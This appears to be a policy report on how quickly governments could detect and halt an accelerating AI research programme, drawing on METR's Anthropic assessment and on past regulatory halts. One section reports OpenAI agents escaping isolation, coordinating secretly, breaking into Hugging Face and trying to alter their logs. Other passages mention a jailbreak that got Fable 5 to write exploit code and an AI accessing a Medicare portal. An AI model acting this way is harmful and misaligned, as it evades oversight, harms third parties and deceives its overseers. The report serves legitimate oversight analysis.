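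A straight line through the two points would reach 100% in early 2028, about two years after the rise began. But two points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the hardest work probably comes last. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so the direction of the change is more believable than its exact size.

Figures on code are larger but harder to interpret. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

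Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated what eight times as much code would mean for research. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. They had some reason to disagree, because Anthropic found that Claude's code in late 2025 was somewhat worse than its employees' code.

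When METR surveyed users of AI tools in May 2026, the median respondent thought the tools had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 in March 2027. If people can judge their own productivity, these answers describe a gentle ramp.

There is reason to doubt that they can. In a trial from early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A later METR trial found the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 mentioned earlier, but its margins of error included no effect.

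Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company tests by checking whether the pace of progress has doubled and stayed there. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind that conclusion was small and poorly framed. METR also criticised Anthropic for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

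### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of a ramp comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team examined internal data on training, compute, staffing and the scores of unreleased models, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team also interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies have given it free use of their models.

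Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement behind this conclusion is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

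METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast.

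This number can be roughly converted into Davidson and Houlden's terms. If the hardware half of progress has continued at its old pace, overall progress at 1.7 times the old pace requires software to improve about 2.4 times as fast as before. The lowest speed-up they consider for full automation is 2. The comparison is loose because benchmark points are a poor substitute for effective compute, but it suggests that part of the jump they place at full automation may already have happened.

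Anthropic's researchers told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assistance, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The researchers' account fits the index. If every result needed every task, the pace would rise only 1.35-fold even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly. AI must therefore also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead.

METR found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop further progress in the next twelve months. This is only weak evidence against the compute objection, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

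Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to avoid helping other developers go faster. Because of the redactions, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's own team disagreed about parts of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and said it was hard to tell by how much.

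The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world use.

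METR also reviewed how Anthropic had described the same risk in August. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

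### The case that little has changed

Ramez Naam interprets the year differently. As described earlier, he has doubts about both the measured progress of OpenAI's systems and the strength of the self-improvement loop.

Some of METR's results support his caution. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and account for part of the doubling, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

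Evidence from public models alone also doesn't rule out Naam's view. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration might have started, but that Mythos was a single data point, which an unusually large increase in training compute might explain.

The reply to this argument is that the newest evidence comes from models nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to thezvi, someone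 looking only at released models could see one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but the internal models rule out that reading.

This is a better reply to the objection from public benchmarks than to Naam, who uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Those companies may be progressing more slowly than Anthropic.

Naam's claim about the loop is also compatible with METR's findings. METR measured how fast Anthropic improves its models while its compute keeps growing, whereas Naam asks whether improvement could sustain itself. Cunningham and his co-authors largely agree with Naam about the present, though they see the feedback strengthening. A company can be well into a ramp before its progress becomes self-sustaining, and a warning would be most useful during that period.

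The evidence for a ramp at Anthropic is fairly good, since an outside team with access to internal data found it and the company's co-founder agrees that AI is speeding up the research. The evidence that AI caused most of the ramp is much weaker, because the 80% figure is a guess. For the industry as a whole, an acceleration of 1.4 is too small to be sure of.

### How long a trend takes to show

An example with invented numbers shows why detection is slow. Suppose a benchmark index normally rises by 15 points a year, and individual models score about 3 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, the newest model will be less than 4 points above the old trend after three months, and a single unusually good model could explain that gap. After five months the gap is about 6 points, twice the usual scatter, and is probably not due to chance.

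| Pace compared with before | Time until the gap is 6 points | Progress made meanwhile, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 10 months' worth |
| 3 times | 10 weeks | 7 months' worth |
| 10 times | 16 days | 5 months' worth |

Analysts could detect a steeper ramp sooner and after less progress, but even the steepest would bring nearly five months' worth of progress before they detected it. The last row also assumes that the company finishes and tests a new model within 16 days. If it finishes one every three months, analysts have to wait for the next model.

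Real data are noisier than this. After a full year of faster growth, METR's confidence interval for the speedup still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. The lower end falls short of the doubling that Anthropic set as its test, while the upper end is well above it.

The Anthropic case also shows how long detection took, at least for the public. METR dates the faster growth from October 2025. According to thezvi, Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its late September 2026 document on its Opus 5.5 model. METR's estimate followed in November, thirteen months after the acceleration began.

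Specialists also underestimated the acceleration. METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Some of the thirteen-month delay was unavoidable, because nobody could have distinguished the acceleration from noise in its first few months. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and writing and redaction added more time. A government with continuous access to the same data might have detected the acceleration by spring 2026.

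### What companies have to tell governments

Governments do not have that access, even though companies use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not say which indicators companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but coverage is uneven.

The missing indicators are fairly easy to list. Drawing partly on *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), an earlier paper by Alan Chan and others, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report:

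- the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, to show whether an explosion is starting;
- how far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs are holding progress back, to show whether one is likely;
- how the company decides to give AI systems a larger role, where they take part in high-stakes research decisions and who oversees them;
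- incidents that involve internal AI systems.

They also propose that companies report to independent auditors as well as to governments, and suggest placing outside evaluators inside some companies. Anthropic has committed to hosting such evaluators, separately from its work with METR. A standing team could avoid starting a new eleven-week study each time, but a company that could redact the team's findings might still keep officials from seeing the evidence.

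Even with such rules, someone would have to decide what counts as the start of an explosion. Chan and colleagues call a precise definition "tricky" and leave it for future work.

Current reporting deadlines mostly concern incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require or ask developers to tell the authorities about certain harmful events.

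| Jurisdiction | Event | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU | Death of a person | 10 days |
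| EU | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In the EU, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. These deadlines are short compared with the time any ramp would take to develop. But faster research is not itself an incident, so a company whose research pace has tripled without hurting anyone has nothing to report under them.

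California comes closest to covering a ramp, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If an acceleration began just after one summary, the state might read about it three months later, but only if the company had noticed it and counted it as a risk.

### Nine days and twelve weeks

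Two incidents from summer 2026 show how long discovery and reporting can take when something has visibly gone wrong. In July, OpenAI put about 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, with each agent supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

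The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI might have taken much longer if the agents had broken into a company with weaker security monitoring or altered their records more successfully.

Reporting deadlines would have added to the nine days. If the attack had met each law's definition and New York's law had been in force, a developer that used all the time allowed would have reported to New York on 23 July, to the EU on 25 July and to California on 4 August, 24 days after the attack began. Tighter deadlines would shorten only the delay after discovery.

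The other delay was much longer, at 84 days. An AI system gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and Australia received a report of it on 10 September. A 72-hour rule would have removed most of the delay if the developer knew early, but only better monitoring could have done so if it found out late.

At twice the old pace, AI makes five and a half months' worth of progress in 84 days. In the median case of Davidson and Houlden's model, it makes a full year's worth within 84 days of full automation.

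## How fast governments have stopped AI models and other technologies

In June 2026 the US government made an AI company withdraw two models about a day after officials heard that one of them had a weakness. The episode gives a rough measure of how long each stage of a halt takes. Governments have a longer record of halts in aviation and finance, where stopping has taken anywhere from seconds to months after a warning.

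### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, hour by hour

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending against cyberattacks.

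A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government had also helped to test the safeguards in the weeks before the release.

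Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on 11 June. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report based on unnamed officials, describes the meetings and calls that followed.

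| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials about the jailbreak, then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Herrera and Nolan |
| 12 June, morning | Bessent, the White House chief of staff and other senior officials meet | Cai and Haslett |
| 12 June, about noon | Officials ask for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who joins a call within 75 minutes | Cai and Haslett |
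| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's directive arrives | Anthropic |
| 12 June, by 10 pm | Both models are offline worldwide | Herrera and Nolan |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
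| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Anthropic |

The estimate of how long the government took to decide depends most on when officials first heard from Amazon, which is also the least certain time. Herrera and Nolan give no hour for Jassy's first call, while Axios reports that Amazon contacted officials on Thursday night. The directive came 32 hours later if officials first heard at nine on Thursday morning, or 17 hours later if they first heard at midnight that night. Anthropic then took the models down in less than five hours.

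Accounts of Friday also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. People on Anthropic's side said that the 90-minute deadline came without warning. If the official is right, the administration used some of its decision time to seek a voluntary withdrawal, and it could have moved faster by starting with an order.

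But the government already distrusted Anthropic before Thursday. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. So the government took about a day to act when it had only one more piece of evidence to consider. It would probably need longer to assess an unfamiliar danger.

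It is also unclear how much the detection depended on luck. Herrera and Nolan write that Jassy raised the jailbreak on a call officials scheduled to discuss something else. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked for the tests. In either case, Amazon could find the weakness because it had access to the model. If a developer had kept the model for its own research, no other company could have tested it and warned the government.

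### An order about nationality

The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if the foreigner is in the United States. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a service that ran on American computers.

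As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. A company that could check might have kept serving Americans, so the worldwide halt resulted partly from how Anthropic ran its service.

The order halted two products but did not stop research or training. It restricted internal use only for foreign employees, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. American staff could lawfully have used Mythos 5 that same evening to help design its successor, so the order did not interrupt the software loop.

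Anthropic could comply quickly because it ran the models on computers it controlled and only had to refuse requests. If it had published the models for download, as some developers do, it could not have recalled the copies. Anthropic also chose to obey. It openly disagreed with the order, and at least one legal expert doubted that the order would hold up, but the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company complied within hours.

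The government may have acted too quickly to assess the risk accurately. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all eight could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed inconsistent with the findings. A White House official said that the National Security Agency had looked at the findings and that the administration felt it had "proof".

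The controls lasted 18 days. During that time Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If the order had been a mistake, customers would have lost access to two new models for less than three weeks. Stopping a company's research by mistake would do far more damage, so officials would probably want stronger evidence first, which would take time to gather.

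The government may react faster to the next dangerous release because of this episode. Anthropic has promised it earlier access to its most capable models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. All these arrangements apply to the release of models, not their internal use.

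### Four hours to clear the sky

The US government's closure of its airspace on 11 September 2001 was one of the fastest large halts on record. At 8:13 a.m., the first of four hijacked airliners stopped answering air traffic controllers. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a controller recognised the hijacking about twelve minutes later, when he heard a hijacker over the radio. The headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, knew of it by 8:32.

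On 11 September 2001, a second airliner hit the World Trade Center at 9:03. According to an FAA chronology, the regional control centre in Boston stopped all departures from its area a minute later. The FAA banned take-offs across the country at 9:25, and at 9:45, after a third airliner had hit the Pentagon, it ordered every aircraft to land. More than 4,500 were in the air. By 12:15, no commercial or private flights were left over the 48 contiguous states.

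The order to land came 80 minutes after the controller's discovery, and carrying it out took another two and a half hours. Existing authority was enough. Controllers routinely direct and divert aircraft, pilots expect to obey them, and regional centres could stop traffic without asking Washington. However, the FAA had never before had to clear the whole sky without advance planning.

Officials also gave the orders verbally and wrote them down afterwards. The aviation news publication AIN (2007) reports that the head of the FAA signed the written ban on take-offs three minutes after she gave it verbally. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) reports that the formal notice suspending all operations came at 11:06, well over an hour after controllers had begun bringing aircraft down.

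The official procedure for hijackings was much less useful, because a rehearsed plan saves time only if the emergency is similar to the one rehearsed. The procedure was designed for a hijacking in which the aircraft would be easy to find, there would be time to pass requests up the chain of command, and the hijackers would not use the aircraft as a weapon. Boston's controllers skipped the prescribed steps and called the military directly, which gave it nine minutes' notice of the first crash. The military got less notice of the other three. When a manager in New York tried to report the second hijacking, her regional managers refused to be disturbed because they were discussing the first.

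Even this halt came too late to stop the four hijacked flights. The last one took off at 8:42, 17 minutes after the controller recognised the first hijacking and 43 minutes before the national ban on take-offs. To keep that flight on the ground, the government would have needed a total latency of less than half an hour from the first sign of trouble. The closure could still have prevented further hijackings, a separate harm with a longer halt window.

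### The Boeing 737 MAX: 135 days or three

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

The FAA learned of both crashes within hours and had the power to ground the 737 MAX throughout, so nearly all the delay came from deciding whether to do so. The FAA and Boeing were considering changes to the aircraft's software or design by 13 November 2018, according to The Business Standard's *Events in Boeing's 737 MAX crisis*, but airlines kept flying it.

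The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX immediately after the second crash either. On 12 March it said it had found "no basis" for a grounding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019). It grounded the planes a day later, after better satellite data showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had followed a track very close to that of the Lion Air flight. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) adds that wreckage had revealed further similarities, and that President Trump had called for a grounding shortly before the FAA ordered one. It is hard to tell how much the evidence and the president each influenced the FAA's decision.

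A single crash can have many causes, so the FAA waited for a pattern. A second, similar crash suggested a fault in the new aircraft's design. Analysts looking for an acceleration in AI research also have difficulty drawing conclusions from a single event, and they too may get the extra evidence only after some of the harm has happened.

Once the FAA decided to ground the 737 MAX, the grounding took effect within hours. The emergency order (FAA, 2019) let aircraft already in flight finish their journeys but barred them from taking off again. Only a few US airlines had to comply, and some of them faced little disruption. American Airlines used the 737 MAX for 85 of its 6,700 departures, and United expected no significant disruption. An AI company ordered to stop its most important research would have a much stronger reason to contest the order.

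The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) describes how investigators found seven safety issues and Boeing submitted new software for testing. In June 2026, by contrast, the government could lift its controls once Anthropic had changed a filter.

### Halts decided years in advance

US stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall too far. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, drops 7% below the previous day's close, all the exchanges halt for 15 minutes. A 13% drop halts trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% drop ends trading for the day.

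These rules, called circuit breakers, stopped the market four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. On 9 March trading halted about four minutes after the market opened, and on 16 March it halted almost immediately. No official had to judge the evidence or call a meeting, because regulators and exchanges had already decided what would trigger a halt.

That earlier work was slow. The first circuit breakers came into force in October 1988, a year after the crash that prompted them. Their thresholds proved too high in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Trading continued because the lowest trigger was a 10% fall. The present thresholds took effect in April 2013, nearly three years after the flash crash.

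An automatic halt also needs a number that everyone accepts. Share prices are public and exact, and computers update the index continuously. There are few exchanges, and they can stop matching orders immediately. A 15-minute pause does so little harm that an occasional false alarm hardly matters. AI research has no comparable number, and METR needed eleven weeks to estimate the acceleration at Anthropic. Ord lists a pause at a set capability level as an option, but it would have to wait for a measurement like METR's.

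### An order that most people ignored

The airlines, the exchanges and Anthropic all obeyed, but governments cannot always count on obedience. According to the FAA's chronology, for example, nearly 12,300 American air traffic controllers went on strike at 7 am on 3 August 1981. Shortly before 11 am, President Reagan told them to return within 48 hours or lose their jobs. The government asked courts for restraining orders, filed criminal complaints against union officials and moved to seize the union's strike fund.

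About 875 controllers, or 7%, returned in time. The government dismissed about 11,400 others and used supervisors and military controllers to keep a reduced schedule of flights running.

The strike is an imperfect comparison for a halt, because Reagan wanted people to start working. A government may be able to stop a data centre by cutting off its power, but it cannot force a controller to direct aircraft. Still, the strike shows that people can defy an order even when it is issued within four hours and backed by strong legal threats. Anthropic obeyed within five hours, but it wanted to stay on good terms with the government. Its obedience is weak evidence of how a company would act if it believed it was months away from a decisive lead.

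### Five years to write a law

The halts in this section relied on existing powers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the authority for US export controls to a 2018 law and explains that the rules fit AI services poorly. The law still let the Commerce Department act within a day. Otherwise, officials would have had to wait for legislators to pass a new one.

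The European Union's AI Act gives an idea of how long that can take:

- On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the Act. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations.
- In December 2023 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament reached a political agreement.
- On 21 May 2024 the governments gave their final approval, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.
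- On 2 August 2025 the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models began to apply.
- On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. It can now fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

The process took 63 months from proposal to enforceable powers. Legislators took 37 months to agree on the text. Most of the remaining 26 months were a deliberate delay that gave companies and regulators time to prepare.

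Legislators can move faster. California's frontier AI law went from first bill to being in force in about a year, during 2025. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, and the president signed it within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks. But the first months of a software-only intelligence explosion might produce nothing as visible as those attacks.

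Slow legislation matters much less if the necessary laws are in place before the emergency. The Commission spent years without the power to make a developer withdraw a model, but it now has that power and can use it without waiting for another law. The years needed to pass a law would delay a future halt only if existing powers did not cover the activity that officials wanted to stop.

### Observed latencies

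In the table, the detection stage ends when the government first knows of the event, the decision stage ends when officials first tell someone to stop, and the order stage ends when a binding instruction exists. So for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the decision stage ends with the 1 pm call. The totals for the 737 MAX end on the day of the grounding, and the row for the AI Act covers only the time needed to create a power.

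| Case | Counted from | Detection | Decision | Order | Compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Release of the models | About 2 days | 13–28 hours | About 4 hours | Under 5 hours | About 3½ days |
| US airspace, 2001 | First hijacked aircraft stops responding | 12 minutes | 80 minutes | Immediate, by voice | 2½ hours | 4 hours |
| Boeing 737 MAX | First crash, 2018 | Hours | 135 days | Same day | Hours | 135 days |
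| Boeing 737 MAX | Second crash, 2019 | Hours | 3 days | Same day | Hours | 3 days |
| US stock trading, 2020 | Index falls 7% | Immediate | Made years earlier | Automatic | Immediate | Seconds at most |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, 2021 | – | 37 months to agree | 26 months until enforcement powers apply | – | 63 months |

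## What it would take to stop AI research inside a company

The June 2026 order withdrew two products, but Anthropic's research continued. To stop the research, a government would need legal power over a company's internal work, officials willing to use that power, and a way to check whether the machines had stopped. Each of these takes time, on top of the detection lag.

### Powers in American law

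Export controls are the only power the US government is known to have used against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the June order the first known case. According to the briefing, such an order can cover a company's internal tools and autonomous agents if foreign staff could use the controlled model through them. The Commerce Department could try to restrict an unreleased model in the same way, and might need only hours to send the letter.

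Export controls are a weak way to stop research inside a company because they restrict who may use a technology. An employer knows its staff's nationalities, so it could send its foreign researchers home and continue with the Americans, whereas Anthropic could not sort its customers that way. Losing those researchers would slow the company down before full automation but would hardly matter afterwards, because AI agents have no nationality and a few American managers could keep a million of them at work.

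The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency block dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The threat behind the emergency must come at least substantially from abroad. Government lawyers could point to a company's foreign investors, or to the risk that a foreign state would steal the model. The company's lawyers would reply that the danger came from a research programme in California. That reply looks strong if officials fear that the company's own AI will escape, but weaker if they fear theft.

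Congress wrote the Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly to make industry produce. It lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. On a bold reading, he could allocate all of a company's chips to defence work, leaving none for research, but this would use a law about production to ban research. The act may be more useful for finding out what companies are doing. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

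Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who now heads a federal task force on AI, argues that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harms from AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Those laws mostly apply to products that reach the public, so they would do little about an unreleased model that is designing its successor. The task force will consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents under existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so its report may show which power officials would choose. If no existing power is enough, Congress would have to pass a law, and even the Patriot Act took 45 days after the September 11 attacks.

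### What the European Commission can order

Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents from developers, test models itself, tell developers to reduce serious risks, and withdraw models. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply mainly to models on the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development that come before a model's release. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exclusion covers an internal model that writes the code for the next commercial one.

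The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold for training compute. The Commission might therefore know about a large training run before the model is released and still lack a clear power to stop it.

Another obstacle is that the leading American companies do much of their work on computers in the United States, which the Commission cannot force anyone to turn off. It can threaten fines and the loss of the European market, but a company that expected a decisive lead within months might accept the fine.

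### Who would decide, and whether they want to

A few senior officials made the decision in June. Next time they would probably consult Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists its other leaders as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a defence undersecretary and the government's personnel chief. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, but the announcement did not mention any power to order a halt.

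By mid-October, the task force had told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do, so its report is due in February 2027. Its charter warns against overregulation.

The administration does not want to slow AI down. Clayton rejected a pause on more advanced models in September, arguing that other countries would move ahead while the United States backed away. Trump has declared his opposition to "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he added at a November summit that "we have to be careful". ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's official replacement for "AI".)

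The US administration's main alternative to regulation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed on 29 September. The accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do. Signing was voluntary, and El Cronista reports that the agreement seems to have no legal force.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Even with every participant willing, this schedule gives them 93 days after signing the accord to hire auditors and 124 days to set standards. The promised controls would monitor for models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways, but none of these commitments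 obliges a company to stop its research.

Pressure to slow AI development, or at least to make slowing it possible, has grown. More than 1,300 employees of the leading US AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, report that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the letter. They argue for starting now to build the option to slow down, without yet deciding whether to use it. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, went further and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development before 2027.

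The Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections may help such proposals, but the president can still veto a bill and decides how to use most existing powers. The June order shows that his administration will act within a day when an outside company reports a specific weakness in a product. But officials who want to lead the world in AI might take a curve that shows research speeding up as good news. Any estimate of how long they would take to decide to stop the research therefore assumes that they would stop it at all, which their stated position makes doubtful.

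### What held officials up in exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has run several exercises in which participants play senior officials during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response. It concludes that the government needs a response plan before a crisis begins.

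Participants in another RAND exercise disagreed about how much time they had because they had different ideas of what "artificial general intelligence" meant (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Those who thought it would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This suggests that officials could lose time arguing about how urgent the situation is before they discuss what to do.

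In table-top exercises in 2026, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members facing a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model that had government backing. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that negotiation was too slow for the crisis and that the governments depended on what the developer chose to tell them. A government that wanted to halt internal research would depend on the developer even more, because there might be no victims outside the company to supply evidence.

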